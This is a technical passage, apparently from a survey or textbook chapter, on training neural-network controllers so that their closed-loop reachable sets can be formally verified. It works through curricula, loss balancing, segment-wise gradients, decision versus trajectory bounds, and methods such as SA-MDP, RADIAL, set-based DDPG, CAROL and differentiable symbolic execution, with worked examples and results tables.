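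Pareto fronts would be useful for control as well, since two volume weights give only two points on a curve. A fuller comparison would train the same controller at many bound weights and measure its task performance and verified horizon at each. Tuning on the test set would be less of a problem for the verified horizon than for certified accuracy, which counts proofs around individual images and so can change with the choice of images. A verified horizon covers every state in the initial set, so there is no test sample to overfit, although task performance would still be measured on sampled runs.

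## Training over long horizons

Bound losses are hardest to use over long horizons because each step of the loop widens an enclosure that earlier steps have already widened. In the scalar loop of the previous section, interval bounds give a half-width of (1 + k)^T r after T steps. With k = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this is about 6 × 10^13 at step 80, while the true half-width is less than 10^−24. A controller not trained for verifiability can produce enclosures like these even if it performs well.

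The gradient of such a loss is *poorly conditioned*, meaning that a small change in the weights can greatly change its size. The derivative of the half-width with respect to k is about 3 × 10^15 at k = 0.5 and about 230 times smaller at k = 0.4, so no single learning rate suits both. If the loss sums the half-widths over all 80 steps, the last five steps make up 87% of the total, so training mostly targets the steps that are least likely to be verified.

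The other limit is memory use, which grows with the number of steps the program differentiates through and with the number of pieces the initial set is split into.

The usual remedy is a *curriculum*, which starts with an easy version of the task, here a short horizon, and makes it harder in stages.

### Raising the target one step at a time

Wu and colleagues want a controller that earns a high reward over a 500-step episode, breaks no limit in sampled runs, and is provably safe for the first K steps. K ranges from 15 to 80 depending on the task. The verifier is α,β-CROWN, which optimises CROWN's slopes and can also treat a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately. Their algorithm works as follows:

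1. Train a controller with an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method, without bounds.
2. Cut the initial set into a grid of cells.
3. Set the target step k to 1.
4. Compute the enclosure of every cell at step k, and collect the failing cells, whose enclosures overlap the unsafe region.
5. Update the weights on the reinforcement learning loss plus a bound loss for the failing cells. Then recompute which cells fail. Repeat until none fail or the number of rounds reaches a limit.
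6. Put every cell whose enclosure at step k comes within a small distance of the unsafe region into a buffer, together with the number k.
7. Raise k by one and return to step 4, until k reaches K.

Each phase starts from a controller that earlier phases have made easy to bound for k − 1 steps, so the enclosures at step k should be only a little worse. Passing cells have an overlap score of zero and contribute no gradient, so training on only the failing cells loses nothing at that moment.

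An update can still break something that an earlier phase had proved. Suppose a drone has to pass one obstacle around step 10 and another around step 30. In phase 30 the failing cells are those that lead to the second obstacle, and the easiest correction may be an earlier turn that leads into the first. The buffer guards against this. It keeps the cells that came close to the first obstacle in phase 10, and the loss continues to include their enclosures at step 10:

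L = L_RL + λ [ C(failing cells at step k) + Σ C(buffered cells at their own steps) ]

Here L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and C is the product overlap score. If a cell still fails when its phase runs out of rounds, it also goes into the buffer because its distance from the unsafe region is zero, so training continues on it in later phases.

A buffer with entries for many steps would need a separate unrolled computation for each step. Wu and colleagues group neighbouring steps, so that one computation up to the last step of a group covers all the cells in that group.

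The buffer does not protect cells that had a comfortable margin, and a phase may end with failures. The algorithm can therefore return a controller that is not provably safe for K steps. Wu and colleagues' published code saves a controller for each k and marks the file names of those that are not fully verified.

This training also adds a large penalty for unsafe states in the sampled episodes. The penalty applies to all 500 steps, so it discourages violations after step K, where the bound loss has no effect.

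### Balancing the two losses

The reinforcement learning loss and the bound loss have unrelated scales, and the bound loss can shrink by orders of magnitude as training succeeds. Wu and colleagues therefore recompute the weight λ from the two losses:

λ = min(λ_max, a × L_RL / L_bound)

where a and λ_max are constants. Suppose a = 0.5, λ_max = 10 and L_RL = 2. If the bound loss is 100, then λ = 0.01 and the bound term adds 1 to the total. If the bound loss is 1, then λ = 1 and the term again adds 1. Once the bound loss has fallen to 0.05, the ratio would require λ = 20, but the cap holds it at 10 and the term adds 0.5. The bound term thus keeps a constant share of the loss until the overlap has almost gone.

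The program has to treat λ as a constant when it differentiates. Otherwise L_bound cancels and the bound term has no gradient of its own. With λ held constant and the cap inactive, the gradient of the bound term is a × L_RL times the gradient of log L_bound. Using the logarithm helps with the conditioning problem. In the scalar example, the derivative of the log half-width at step 80 is 53 at k = 0.5 and 57 at k = 0.4, while the derivatives of the half-width itself differ by a factor of 230.

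A policy-gradient loss can be negative, in which case the formula would give a negative λ and reward overlap. Wu and colleagues describe λ as depending on the magnitudes of the two losses, so their program presumably uses absolute values.

They also clip the bound loss to a fixed range for stability. A plain clip has zero gradient above its ceiling, so a cell with a huge enclosure would not affect the update. Raising k slowly probably keeps most cells below the ceiling.

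### Choosing where to split

A fine grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of state components grows. Wu and colleagues' largest task is a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 components. Its initial set is 1.0 wide in one position coordinate, 0.2 wide in the other two, and 0.1 wide in each of the remaining nine components. Their verifier can refine cells down to a precision of 0.00625. If that is the side length of a cell, dividing the whole initial set that finely would make about 10^16 cells.

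They therefore cut cells first along the components that appear in the safety limits, which for a drone are its position and angles. To choose among components, they compute the derivative of the overlap score at some step with respect to the cell's radius in each component, and cut along the one with the largest derivative. They stop at a fixed number of cells, and the verifier can then refine individual cells further during training.

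This rule ignores the cell's width in each component. Halving a component's radius reduces the score by roughly the derivative times half the radius. For a component with derivative 1.2 and radius 0.05, that would lower the score by about 0.03. For one with derivative 0.3 and radius 0.5, it would lower the score by about 0.075, but the rule chooses the first. Multiplying each derivative by the component's radius would fix this. The change would matter little in the lane task, where the three radii are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25, but more for the quadrotor, where the radii differ by a factor of ten.

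### Back-propagating through the last segment

Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into segments and bound them one after another, like the blocks described earlier. The program differentiates only through the last segment and treats the box at its start as fixed, so memory use depends on the length of the segment and not on k.

Truncating the gradient to the last segment leaves the chained bound sound, but the gradient then omits the weights' effect on the box at the start of that segment. If a scalar loop starts with half-width r and each of n equal segments multiplies the half-width by g(k), the full derivative of the final half-width with respect to k is n g^(n−1) g′ r. The truncated derivative is g^(n−1) g′ r, which has the same sign but is n times smaller.

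When the state has several components, the truncated gradient can also point in the wrong direction. If a car reaches the last segment too fast to stop before an obstacle, it should have braked in an earlier segment, but the truncated gradient can only push the controller to brake harder in the last one. Because the weights are the same at every step, this may also produce earlier braking, but it isn't guaranteed to.

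Wu and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a controller trained to be safe for k steps may end step k close to the unsafe region and moving towards it, so that no small change to the weights makes step k + 1 safe. They reduce the risk by bounding and differentiating through a segment of several new steps at a time. The segment needs to be long enough for the system to stop or turn.

Their first ablation compares the time for 20 training epochs on a single cell, with and without segments.

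| Task | Horizon in steps | Seconds with segments | Seconds without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| | 10 | 9.4 | 38.1 |
| | 20 | 24.8 | 185.5 |
| Vehicle avoiding moving obstacles | 5 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
| | 20 | 25.5 | 187.1 |
| 2D quadrotor | 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| | 20 | 19.6 | 152.1 |
| 3D quadrotor | 5 | 31.0 | 30.9 |
| | 8 | 49.9 | 403.6 |

Without segments, training for lane following takes 19 times as long when the horizon grows from 5 to 20 steps. Training for the 3D quadrotor takes 13 times as long for only three more steps, so its 15-step target would have been infeasible or nearly so. With segments, training time grows no faster than the horizon. The ablation does not compare the resulting controllers, so the effect of truncating the gradient on the number of verified steps is unknown.

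### Separate controllers for the regions that remain

After the last phase, Wu and colleagues verify the controller on every cell for the whole horizon. Usually some cells fail. They then stop looking for one controller that works everywhere:

1. Store the proved cells together with the current weights.
2. Group the failing cells by the limits they may break. With two obstacles there are at most three groups, for cells that may hit the first, the second or both.
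3. Copy the controller for each group and train the copy on that group's cells with the same curriculum.
4. Verify each copy on its group, store what it proves, and repeat with whatever is left.

At the start of an episode, the system uses a table to look up the controller whose proved region contains the initial state, then runs that controller for the whole episode. A complete proof covers each initial state, so combining the controllers leaves no gap in the guarantee. The system must know its initial state well enough to choose the right controller.

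Every successful round leaves fewer cells to verify, and training on a new group can't undo an earlier proof because the stored weights no longer change. But the procedure may never end. If the initial set contains a state from which no controller can stay safe, or one for which the bounds never become tight enough, the last cells will fail however many new copies the program trains.

The second ablation measures how much the extra controllers add.

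| Task | Steps to prove | Cells proved with one controller | Controllers needed to prove all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 100% | 1 |
| Vehicle avoiding moving obstacles | 50 | 99.0% | 2 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 97.6% | 4 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 96.9% | 2 |
| 3D quadrotor | 15 | 74.7% | More than one |

In the first four tasks, the curriculum was nearly sufficient on its own, and the extra controllers handled the corner cases. On the 3D quadrotor, however, a single controller left a quarter of the cells unproved, even though that task has the shortest horizon. A step lasts 0.02 seconds for both quadrotors, so 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds and 50 steps cover one second.

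### What a warm start changes

Wu and colleagues' algorithm begins with a trained controller, so it is less obviously a case of training for verifiability from the start. But the trained controller is only a first guess, and the algorithm keeps updating all the weights on the reward and the bounds together, over the whole initial set. Network repair, by contrast, retrains only the parts responsible for a known fault. The algorithm's final stage, which makes copies for the failing groups, is closer to repair.

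The warm start mainly avoids the huge enclosures that occur early in training. As reported earlier, ordinary safe reinforcement learning produced lane-keeping controllers that the verifier could prove safe for 7 or 8 steps. A curriculum that starts from a similar controller should pass its first few phases with little training. By the time the horizon is long enough for the bounds to grow, the weights have adapted to them.

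A warm start is not always necessary. Chaudhury and colleagues trained their unicycle controller from random weights over its full horizon, though their task was short and its state small. A controller trained from random weights has not already learned a driving style that is hard to prove safe. A pre-trained controller may pass close to obstacles because that earns more reward, and then get stuck in the kind of trap described above.

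Training moved the controller further from its starting point in some tasks than in others. In lane following, the final controller earned much less reward than controllers trained only with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the bound loss changed how it drove. In the other tasks, the rewards were similar.

Neither ablation separates the effects of the warm start, the buffer and the step-by-step curriculum. Running the same algorithm from random weights would show whether pre-training only saves time or also determines which controllers training can find. I expect pre-training to matter more as the horizon grows, since a random controller gives the worst bounds over the longest horizons.

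### A growing horizon and a shrinking radius

Shen and Chou use the bound loss from the first iteration, next to an ordinary loss on recorded data. They collect the data by running a simple existing controller on randomly chosen references. The neural controller learns to reproduce the recorded actions and to bring the simulated state to the recorded next state. Later steps of each rollout count more. The bound loss for one rollout is

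log(1 + V)

where V is the sum of the widths of all the state components over all the steps. The total loss adds the average of this over the rollouts, multiplied by a fixed weight.

The logarithm plays the same role in this loss as the changing λ does in the other algorithm. The logarithm's gradient is the gradient of V divided by 1 + V, so halving a very large enclosure reduces the loss about as much as halving a large one. The formula weights every component's width equally, although the units differ.

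Training starts with one-step rollouts and lengthens them to the target horizon on a logarithmic schedule. At the same time, the radius ε of the initial set shrinks from a larger value to its target. Certified training of classifiers usually does the reverse, raising the radius gradually from zero or close to it. Shen and Chou use a curriculum because long rollouts and large radii early in training produce very large sets and a poorly conditioned loss. They say less about why the radius should shrink, but two explanations seem plausible.

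A larger radius can offset a shorter horizon, and vice versa. If the enclosure grows by 20% per step, the widths over ten steps sum to 26 times the width after one step, so a one-step rollout needs a radius 26 times larger to produce a bound loss of the same size. A classifier has a fixed depth, so its training can vary only the radius.

Second, the enclosures at later steps are usually larger than the initial set, and one-step training with a large radius teaches the network to behave well over sets of that size. But a large radius also makes more ReLUs unstable at the start, and the resulting relaxation error can pull the weights in the wrong direction, as the previous section showed. Shen and Chou do not report training with a fixed or growing radius, so we can't tell from their results which effect is stronger.

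Their schedule also lengthens the horizon regardless of how well the controller performs at the current one. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) gives evidence against this from a related problem. It trains a network to score each state by whether the system can reach a goal safely in the time left, and does not use a bound loss. Lengthening the horizon at a steady rate was not enough, because errors at short horizons spread into longer ones. The paper's training method pauses at evenly spaced checkpoints, tests the network on held-out states, and lengthens the horizon only if the error is below a threshold. It also recomputes the training targets at each checkpoint, because old ones become outdated as the horizon grows. The paper calls this feedback critical for stable training with 13 state components.

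Wu and colleagues' algorithm falls between the two. It checks every cell before moving on, but its limit on rounds lets it continue even if some cells still fail. Requiring every cell to pass would be stricter, but a single unprovable cell would then stop training permanently.

### Results on pushing and flying

Shen and Chou tested this training on two tasks. In the first, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position, and the state consists of the block's position and angle and the pusher's position. In the second, a quadrotor with 12 state components follows velocity commands. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Shen and Chou trained models of the dynamics with the same bound loss.

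Over 1,000 random initial sets, the certified networks predicted and tracked only slightly worse than ordinarily trained ones, and their enclosures were much tighter. Simulating 64 sampled states from each initial set and taking the smallest box around the results gave a lower limit on the true reachable set's size. The certified networks' enclosures were much closer to this limit than the ordinary networks' were. But 64 samples cover a set of 12-component states thinly, so the true reachable sets were probably larger than these boxes, and the enclosures were probably tighter than the comparison suggests.

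Training a controller with the bound loss can shrink the enclosure by making the controlled system itself spread less, but training a dynamics model with it changes only the model, not how the real block or drone moves. A model that predicted the same next state from every state would have an enclosure of zero width and would be useless. The prediction loss prevents this, so it matters more here than the corresponding loss does for a controller.

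The certified models also helped when the planner did not use reachable sets. Planning with ordinary and certified models worked about equally well under small disturbances, but the ordinary models did much worse under large ones, especially on the quadrotor.

Shen and Chou also tested the method on the quadrotor over horizons up to five times the length of the main test. They divided the volume of each enclosure by the volume from dense sampling, and the table gives the median ratio.

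| Length of rollout | 1× | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-time model | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Continuous-time controller | 1.86 | 2.16 | 3.83 | 3.87 | 18.62 |
| Continuous-time controller, 8 pieces | 1.92 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.04 | 6.24 |

The eight pieces come from splitting the initial set along the roll, pitch and yaw angles, which set the direction of the thrust. Splitting cut the ratio at the longest horizon from 18.6 to 6.2 and the share of runs whose enclosure became infinitely large from 42% to 24%.

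These infinite cases matter more than the ratios, which leave them out. Suppose the 42% refers to the longest horizon and infinite runs count as the worst. Without splitting, the median of all runs would then be at about the 86th percentile of the finite ones, and with splitting at about the 66th. The improvement from splitting is therefore probably larger than the fall from 18.6 to 6.2. Leaving out the infinite cases can also explain why splitting seems to make things worse at twice the length, since it turns some infinite cases into finite but loose ones, which then enter the median.

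The finite ratios also reflect fairly small excesses in each component. If the volume covers all 12 components, a ratio of 18.6 means the enclosure is about 28% too wide in each component on average. The discrete-time model has only the three position components, so its ratio of 1.89 means an average excess of about 24%. The two are similar by this measure, and the main difference is that the continuous-time bounds sometimes fail altogether.

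## Bounding one decision and bounding a whole trajectory

The losses described so far follow a set of states through the closed loop, often for many steps, and bound every state the loop can reach. We call this a *trajectory bound*. Much of the work on certified or robust reinforcement learning instead uses a *decision bound*, which limits how much the controller's action can change when the sensor reading of a single state is slightly wrong. The two are easy to confuse because both come from bound propagation and enter the loss as an extra term. But a small decision bound doesn't imply a small trajectory bound, because the loop may amplify each error in later steps.

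### How a small error grows

Run the loop twice from the same start, once with exact sensor readings and once with readings that are wrong by up to ε. Let e(t) be the distance between the two states at step t. Two effects determine the next distance:

- The wrong reading changes the action, which moves the next state by at most δ.
- The two states already differ by e(t). With exact readings, one step of the loop multiplies any such difference by at most L.

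Adding the two effects gives

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + δ

Since e(0) = 0, the error after t steps is at most δ(1 + L + ... + L^(t−1)). With δ = 0.01 and L = 1.1, this bound is about 11.6 after 50 steps. If L is 0.9 instead, the bound never exceeds 0.1.

A decision bound limits δ but not L, which depends on both the plant and the controller. Training on decisions alone can raise L. For example, without control, the state of the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) moves 10% further from zero at each step. If the controller applies u = −k times the reading, then δ = kε and L = |1.1 − k|.

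| Gain k | Decision bound δ | L | Largest error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05ε | 1.05 | 10.5ε |
| 0.1 | 0.1ε | 1 | 5ε |
| 0.5 | 0.5ε | 0.6 | 1.25ε |
| 1.1 | 1.1ε | 0 | 1.1ε |

Raising the gain from 0.05 to 1.1 makes the decision bound 22 times larger but cuts the trajectory error to about a tenth. These errors actually occur if every reading is wrong by ε in the same direction. At a gain of k = 0 the action never changes, so the decision bound is zero, but the loop multiplies any difference between two starting states by 117 over 50 steps.

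A controller with a perfect decision bound can still be wrong. For example, a controller that steers hard left for every input has δ = 0.

### Early bounds on single decisions

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP. An adversary replaces each reading with any state in a small set around the true one, but the system still evolves from the true state. They proved that the adversary can lower the controller's expected total reward by at most α times D, where D is the largest *total variation distance*, over all states, between the action probabilities with the true reading and with a false one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

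This theorem connects single decisions to whole runs, but only weakly. With rewards between −R and R and a discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800R. The discounted total reward can't fall by more than 200R anyway, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. The bound also takes the maximum over all states, while training visits only some of them.

The theorem nevertheless motivates a penalty on how much the action distribution changes. For a controller that adds noise of fixed spread to a mean action, the penalty is half the squared distance between the mean actions, scaled by the spread, and it includes no term for the plant.

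In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a similar loss from IBP for a method called RADIAL. The total loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times a robust loss. For a controller that picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, the robust loss measures how far the intervals around these estimates overlap. Suppose the chosen action has an estimate of 2, another has 1, and a false reading can move either by up to 0.4. The intervals [1.6, 2.4] and [0.6, 1.4] don't overlap, so no reading in the set can change the choice. RADIAL also requires a margin of half the difference between the estimates, here 0.5. The gap between the intervals is only 0.2, so the loss counts an overlap of 0.3. It multiplies this overlap by the difference between the estimates, here 1, because confusing two nearly equal actions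 does little harm.

In the RADIAL paper's experiments, agents trained with RADIAL resisted perturbations up to five times stronger than those trained with earlier methods did, and training took 2 to 10 times less computation than with the SA-MDP penalty. The paper avoids the name "certified defense" because such training cannot certify unseen data. It also estimates the effect of perturbations on a whole run. At each step, its test finds the actions that a false reading could cause, takes the one to which the network assigns the lowest value, and continues from there. The result is not a bound, because an action with a higher value now may lead to a worse state later.

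A decision bound also covers only the perturbations it was built for. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) changed the brightness, contrast and rotation of controllers' input images. Ordinarily trained controllers withstood these changes better than those trained with the SA-MDP penalty or RADIAL.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

Wendl, Koller, Ladner and Althoff made the action's whole set of possible values part of the training signal, in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They started from DDPG, which trains the controller, called the *actor*, together with a critic that estimates future reward. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

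1. Represent all possible readings of the current state as a zonotope, a box of radius ε around the state.
2. Push the zonotope through the actor to get a zonotope of actions.
3. Apply the centre of the action zonotope, with exploration noise, to the system. Store the state, the action zonotope, the reward and the next state.
4. For a batch of stored transitions, push the readings and actions together through the critic to get a zonotope of value estimates.
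5. Update the critic and then the actor.

If c is the centre of the value zonotope, d its diameter and y the usual target (the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state), the critic's loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(d)

The first term is the squared error at the centre, and the second decreases as the diameter d shrinks. In the experiments η was 0.01 and ε was 0.1, so halving d lowers the loss by 0.069. Moving the centre from its target to a point 0.37 away raises the loss by the same amount. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a critic that ignored its input would have a loss of minus infinity. A small η keeps training away from this solution. With η = 1 the critic's estimates varied too little, and training had difficulty converging.

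The gradient of this loss is a zonotope, so each point in the output set has its own gradient. For the value zonotope 2 + 0.3z₁ − 0.1z₂, with target 1.5 and η/ε = 0.1, the gradient at the centre is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Each generator's gradient has the same sign as the generator and a magnitude of 0.1 divided by the zonotope's radius of 0.4, or 0.25. The gradient zonotope is therefore 0.5 + 0.25z₁ − 0.25z₂. The highest output, 2.4, gets a gradient of 1.0, and the lowest, 1.6, gets 0. A descent step lowers the highest output and leaves the lowest unchanged, which moves the set towards the target and shrinks it. The program passes this gradient set backwards through the layers to update the weights.

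For the actor, the centre of the gradient set is the ordinary DDPG gradient, which raises the estimated reward. A weight ω between 0 and 1 decides what the generators penalise:

- With ω = 1 they penalise the diameter of the action set. The critic then needs no sets, so it can train in the ordinary way. This variant is SA-PC (set-based actor, point-based critic).
- With ω = 0 they penalise the diameter of the value set, so an action may vary freely if the variation hardly changes the estimated reward. This requires sets in both networks, a variant called SA-SC.

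In both variants the set covers a single decision, because the next state in step 3 is one point and neither variant propagates an enclosure through the plant. SA-SC accounts for later steps through the critic's estimate of future reward, but that estimate is learned and is not a bound.

Wendl and colleagues therefore used CORA, a reachability toolbox that also works with zonotopes, to verify the closed loop after training. From a given starting state, CORA adds the measurement uncertainty at every time step and encloses all states reachable within the horizon of 3 or 8 seconds. When the reward falls with the distance from a goal state, the enclosure also gives a guaranteed minimum reward.

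The printed formula for this minimum wrongly adds the weighted deviations of different state components before taking absolute values, so opposite deviations cancel. For example, if the enclosure of a vehicle's position is centred on its goal, and the vehicle can be 1 unit too far right exactly when it is 1 unit too low, the formula counts no deviation, though the true total is 2. Adding the weighted widths of the components separately would avoid this, and the software may well do so. The error affects the guaranteed rewards but not the enclosures.

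The main comparison pitted set-based controllers against controllers trained with ordinary DDPG and controllers trained on attacks, which are individual bad readings. The test systems were a drone that moves only vertically, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, an inverted pendulum, and a vehicle that must drive around an obstacle. The set-based controllers could be verified for perturbations up to 9 times larger than the others could. Controllers trained on attacks did better than ordinary ones when tested with the same attacks, but their guaranteed rewards were no better.

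Four toolboxes also tried to verify the controllers for the obstacle task. The table gives the time in seconds.

| Toolbox | Ordinary controller | Set-based controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423.45 | 1.99 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130.12 | 20.65 |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.49 |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903.24 |

The speedup is about 210-fold in CORA and 6-fold in CROWN-Reach. Some of the benefit probably comes from training with the same kind of set that CORA uses. But much of it carries over to the other toolboxes, since the set-based controller also passed in all of them.

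Training on single decisions helps so much with whole trajectories here because it narrows the action set, which makes δ smaller at every step of the recursion, and reduces the looseness that each pass through the network adds. The reward, not the set term, keeps L small, because a controller that lets the pendulum fall or the drone drift earns little reward. In the linear example above, a strong enough reward term would likewise stop the gain from falling towards zero. I expect the benefit to be smaller for a task whose reward tolerated drift.

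SA-PC gave the best guaranteed rewards under large perturbations but could do worse than ordinary DDPG under small or zero ones. Its vertical drone, for example, flew more slowly and reached the goal later, as would be expected if the controller responded less strongly to the state. Choosing ω between 0 and 1 recovered the reward at small perturbations and kept much of the robustness at large ones. Increasing the actor's weight on the set term only slightly lowered the reward near zero perturbation, until the weight was so large that training stopped converging well.

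On the three smaller tasks whose training times the paper reports, SA-PC took about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as ordinary DDPG, and SA-SC took 4 to 5 times as long. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, SA-PC took nearly 8 times as long. No toolbox could verify Hopper's closed loop, so the controllers were tested only with attacks and random noise, and SA-PC did better than the other methods. Even with no noise, its worst runs were better than those of controllers trained on attacks.

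### CAROL: a certificate on the reward of a trajectory

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) bounds the total reward of a run. Its framework, CAROL, uses *abstract interpretation*, a program-analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. When the sets are boxes, this amounts to IBP through the whole loop. The analysis requires equations for the system, which reinforcement learning usually lacks, so CAROL also learns a neural model of the system from data.

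To certify a controller, CAROL samples a starting state and repeats four steps up to the horizon:

1. Widen the current box of states by ε to cover all possible readings.
2. Push the widened box through the controller to get a box of actions.
3. Push the states and actions through the learned model to get a box of next states and an interval for the reward, both widened by an estimate of the model's error.
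4. Add the reward interval to the running total.

The reward from that starting state is at least the lower end of the total, whatever the adversary does. CAROL averages this lower bound over many sampled starting states.

Yang and colleagues give a small example with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) plus random noise and the reward x + u. The state starts at 1, the controller's action equals its reading of the state, and an adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.5. If we leave out the noise, which averages to zero, the first reading lies in [0.5, 1.5], and so does the action. The first reward and the next state then both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second reading lies in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5]. The total of the two rewards is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without an adversary.

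Here the intervals are exact because the state and the action move the total in the same direction. They would be loose for a controller that pushes the state back towards zero, as in the lane example.

Training minimises an ordinary reinforcement learning loss subject to a limit on the gap between the normal reward and the certified worst case. A multiplier on the gap rises when the gap is above the limit and falls when it is below. The method can compute the gap over any number of steps, but Yang and colleagues set the training horizon to one step in every experiment. The bound used in training therefore covers one decision and its immediate effect on the reward and the state. They bound the whole trajectory only after training, for the certificate.

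The CAROL experiments used four simulated walking robots whose episodes last 1,000 steps. Most certificates were computed with CROWN instead of IBP, and for a perturbation of 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller than in training. Even so, the certified reward was no longer good at 10 steps for Ant, a four-legged robot, and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Up to those horizons, CAROL's certified rewards were better than those of controllers trained with the SA-MDP penalty, with RADIAL, or with MBPO, CAROL's base algorithm, which also learns a model but has no robustness term.

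The table gives each controller's average reward over 100 full episodes, first without an adversary and then under a strong attack with the perturbation used in training.

| Robot | MBPO | SA-MDP penalty | RADIAL | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
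| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

MBPO is the fairest comparison, because the other two methods use a different base algorithm without a learned model. Compared with MBPO, CAROL raised the reward under attack on all four robots, most of all on Ant. On HalfCheetah, its reward without an adversary was about a quarter lower, and its results varied widely between episodes. Each training step took about twice as long.

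The certificate is a lower bound on an average reward over sampled starts, so it doesn't rule out an unsafe state on a particular run. It also holds only with a certain probability, since the model's error can exceed the estimate. Yang and colleagues use an error estimate that covers 90% of cases at each step, and their proof multiplies these probabilities along the run. Over 10 steps, this leaves only a 35% probability that every step is covered.

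For runs that are not covered, the proof uses the error recursion again, with the model's largest error as δ. For L, it multiplies how strongly the model's output reacts to its inputs by how strongly the controller reacts to the state. This product leaves out the state's direct effect on the next state. If the plant is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) and the controller always outputs zero, the product is zero, but errors grow by 10% per step. The theorem's correction term can therefore be too small.

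### When the system branches

The recursion assumes that nearby states stay fairly close after one step, which is not true of systems with switches. If a thermostat turns the heating on below a threshold, a room just below the threshold warms while a room just above it cools, even though their temperatures are almost the same. No finite L holds across this jump, so bounds that rely on smoothness fail there.

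A ReLU is also a switch, but two straight lines can enclose it tightly because its two branches meet at zero. When a switch's branches don't meet, a verifier can follow each branch separately, which produces up to 2^20 paths for a 20-step loop with one two-way switch per step. Or it can *join* the branches after each switch by taking the smallest box that contains both results.

A further problem for training is that the weights may affect the outcome only by deciding which branch the system takes. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives an example in which a network computes y from an input x in [−5, 5]. If y ≤ 1, the program sets z = x + 10, and otherwise z = x − 5. The result is safe if z ≤ 1. If the network's output lies in [−2, 2], both branches are possible. The first gives z in [5, 15], which is unsafe, and the second gives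 z in [−10, 0], which is safe. Joining them gives [−10, 15]. Neither end of this interval depends on the weights, so a loss on it has zero gradient, even though the program would be safe if the network output only values above 1.

Differentiable Symbolic Execution (DSE) gives each branch a probability equal to the share of the box that enters it. Here three quarters of [−2, 2] lies at or below 1, so the unsafe branch has probability 0.75. DSE samples paths through the program with these probabilities, uses the boxes along each path to compute a worst-case loss, and averages the losses. On the unsafe path the loss is 1 plus the distance from the box to the safe region, or 1 + 4 = 5, so the expected loss is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75.

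Both the probability of a path and the loss on it can depend on the weights. The gradient of the expected loss is therefore the average of two terms:

∇(loss of the path) + (loss of the path) × ∇ log(probability of the path)

The second term is the REINFORCE estimator, a standard reinforcement learning method for differentiating through random choices. Standard REINFORCE needs only this term because its path rewards don't depend directly on the weights. In the example, only the second term is nonzero. Raising the upper limit of y by a small amount lowers the expected loss by 0.94 times that amount, and raising the lower limit lowers it by 0.31 times that amount. Training therefore pushes y upwards until the whole box lies above 1 and the unsafe branch disappears.

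If the expected loss is exactly zero, every possible path is safe. But training only estimates this loss from 50 sampled paths per piece of the initial set, and all 50 samples will miss a path with a probability of 1% about 60% of the time. After training, Yang and Chaudhuri run a sound verifier that cuts the initial set into at least 10,000 pieces and follows the boxes from each one. They measure the share of the resulting paths that are provably safe.

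They compared DSE with DiffAI+, their extension of DiffAI, an earlier method that trains networks on bounds from abstract interpretation. DiffAI+ joins branches after every switch and splits the initial set into 100 pieces to tighten the bounds. DSE and DiffAI+ both used boxes and added the safety loss to an ordinary loss on example data. The table gives the provably safe share.

| Program | Examples | DiffAI+ | DSE |
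|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 20 steps | 200 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Aircraft avoiding another, 15 steps | 150 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| | 7,500 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Two vehicles on a racetrack, 20 steps | 200 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

In the racetrack task, the examples come from a planner that avoids walls but ignores the other vehicle, so the two vehicles could learn to avoid each other only from the safety loss. DSE also trained faster. On the racetrack, for example, it took about 13 hours, while DiffAI+ took more than 17. In some settings, DSE fitted the example data slightly worse.

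Results on five tiny programs show where DSE's advantage comes from. In one program, one branch is always safe and the other becomes safe if the network's output changes smoothly. Both DiffAI+ and DSE made this program fully safe. In another, where the network only chooses the branch, DiffAI+ scored 0 and DSE scored 1. I expect DSE to offer little advantage on smooth systems, because they resemble the first program.

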